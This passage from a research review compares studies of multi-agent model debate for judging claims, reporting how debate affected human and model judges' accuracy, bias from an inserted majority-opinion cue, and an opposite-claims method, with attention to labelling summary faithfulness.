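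When the debaters fail to agree and another judge decides, that judge may have its own expectation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, in three short turns each. The judges, either people or weaker models, picked a statement before and after the debate.

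People improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. They did not improve when they heard from a single adviser arguing for one statement (51.3% before and 48.8% after), so hearing opposing arguments seems to matter. The results for models were mixed. When the researchers had not manipulated the judges' starting beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

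Carro and colleagues also had groups of model judges discuss the answer. In groups of similar judges, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs, even when the correct judges had been more confident. In diverse groups, the pattern reversed. Splitting the judges equally avoids starting with a minority, but one can form as soon as a judge changes sides. Using different models might then make a correct minority less likely to give up its answer.

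The judges in this study had no document that settled the question, so they may have been easier to mislead than a judge checking a summary's claim about what the council paid, which the article does settle. The article doesn't settle whether "opens in March" is correct, so the decider's expectation could easily determine the verdict on that claim.

### Debate with a majority opinion in the prompt

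*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test with an inserted cue. A judge compared two answers, a critic gave its own assessment, and the judge could then revise its verdict. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, but the judge's starting verdict was not assigned. The researchers ran the debates with and without a line, shown to every participant, saying that most people preferred one of the answers.

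Before any debate, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same verdict with and without the line on 72.8% of the pairs from the MT-Bench dataset and 68.9% of those from the CALM-Alignment dataset. The table shows how debate with each of four critics affected these figures.

| Critic | MT-Bench, after 1 round | After 3 rounds | CALM-Alignment, after 1 round | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
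| The same Qwen model | 68.7% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6% | 64.4% | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.1% | 73.1% | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 67.5% | 59.2% | 60.8% |

Consistency fell in the first round with every critic and stayed lower with most of them. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias.

Another possible explanation is that debate makes verdicts less repeatable. The researchers also compared verdicts with and without an extra reasoning step, which doesn't suggest an answer. In the first round, consistency fell more on that test than on the majority-opinion test, for every critic in the table and on both datasets. With DeepSeek-V3 on MT-Bench, it fell by 15.1 points with the reasoning step and 8.6 points with the majority opinion. Running each debate twice without the majority opinion would have shown how much of the change was noise.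 Under either explanation, the results don't support the idea that a critic encouraged to disagree will neutralise a cue that all the participants have read.

Ma and colleagues had better results when the judges did not talk to each other. Several models judged separately, and another model read their verdicts and wrote its own. This reduced bias compared with a single judge.

### Opposite claims instead of opposite verdicts

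Gupta, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CSMAD*, object that assigned positions can inject false arguments into a debate. They instead give one model instance the original claim and another a contradictory one, and each decides freely whether its own claim is true. If one accepts and the other rejects, the case is nearly settled. If both accept or both reject, the instances exchange reasons and try again before a final judge decides.

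They compared the methods on yes/no questions rewritten as statements (BoolQ) and on scientific claims (SciFact). The figures are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the true and false classes.

| Method | Assigned positions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BoolQ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SciFact | Qwen3 8B, BoolQ | Qwen3 8B, SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative debate | No | 80.5 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 59.4 |
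| Adversarial debate | Yes | 78.9 | 73.8 | 66.3 | 58.8 |
| CFMAD | Yes | 82.3 | 75.6 | 70.4 | 60.5 |
| CSMAD | No | 84.3 | 77.6 | 75.2 | 64.7 |

Gupta and colleagues' own method did best throughout. But CFMAD, which also assigns positions, beat collaborative debate in three of the four columns, so the table is weak evidence against assigning positions as such. The comparison does not include MADISSE, and none of the items are summaries.

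Opposite claims could still suit summary labelling if double rejections were handled differently. For "The council paid the full £2.4 million", the second instance might receive "The council paid only part of the £2.4 million". The article supports the second claim and contradicts the first, so the result is clear. For "The library dates from 1936", the opposite might be "The library dates from the 1950s", and the article supports neither. Gupta and colleagues would treat this double rejection as inconclusive and start a debate, because one of the claims could still be true, but for a faithfulness label, rejecting the original claim is enough.
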